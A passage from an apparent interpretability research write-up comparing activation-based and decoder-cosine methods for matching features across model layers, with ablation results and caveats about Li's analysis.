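All four methods were wrong for only 1% to 3% of pairs. Activation cosine alone made fewer mistakes overall than the two weight-based cosines together, and adding decoder cosine and relative strength reduced the number further. The comparison somewhat favours activation cosine, because matching by decoder cosine had already selected pairs with similar directions. Li also added the three activation-based methods after seeing the main results. In a second sample of features, the last two methods in the table again made fewer mistakes than the weight-based one, but Li gives no figures for activation cosine alone in that sample.

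The layers after the ablation can still change the outcome. The rank correlation between the difference at the edited layer and the difference at the output was 0.98 with one block remaining and 0.86 with six. One pair differed by only 0.18 at the edited layer but by 0.45 at the output, and the mismatch recurred on a third set of images. Such cases are possible because later layers can change the angle between two decoder vectors, but Li found only one that persisted.

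Neither decoder cosine nor co-activation can replace ablation as a test of function. Within a layer, a low value of either measure is a good reason to expect that substituting one feature for another would have a different effect. A low decoder cosine is much weaker evidence against a causal link between features in different layers. For these links, co-activation is useful mainly for finding candidates to ablate, and a high decoder cosine between an update and its target is a reason to test that pair first.
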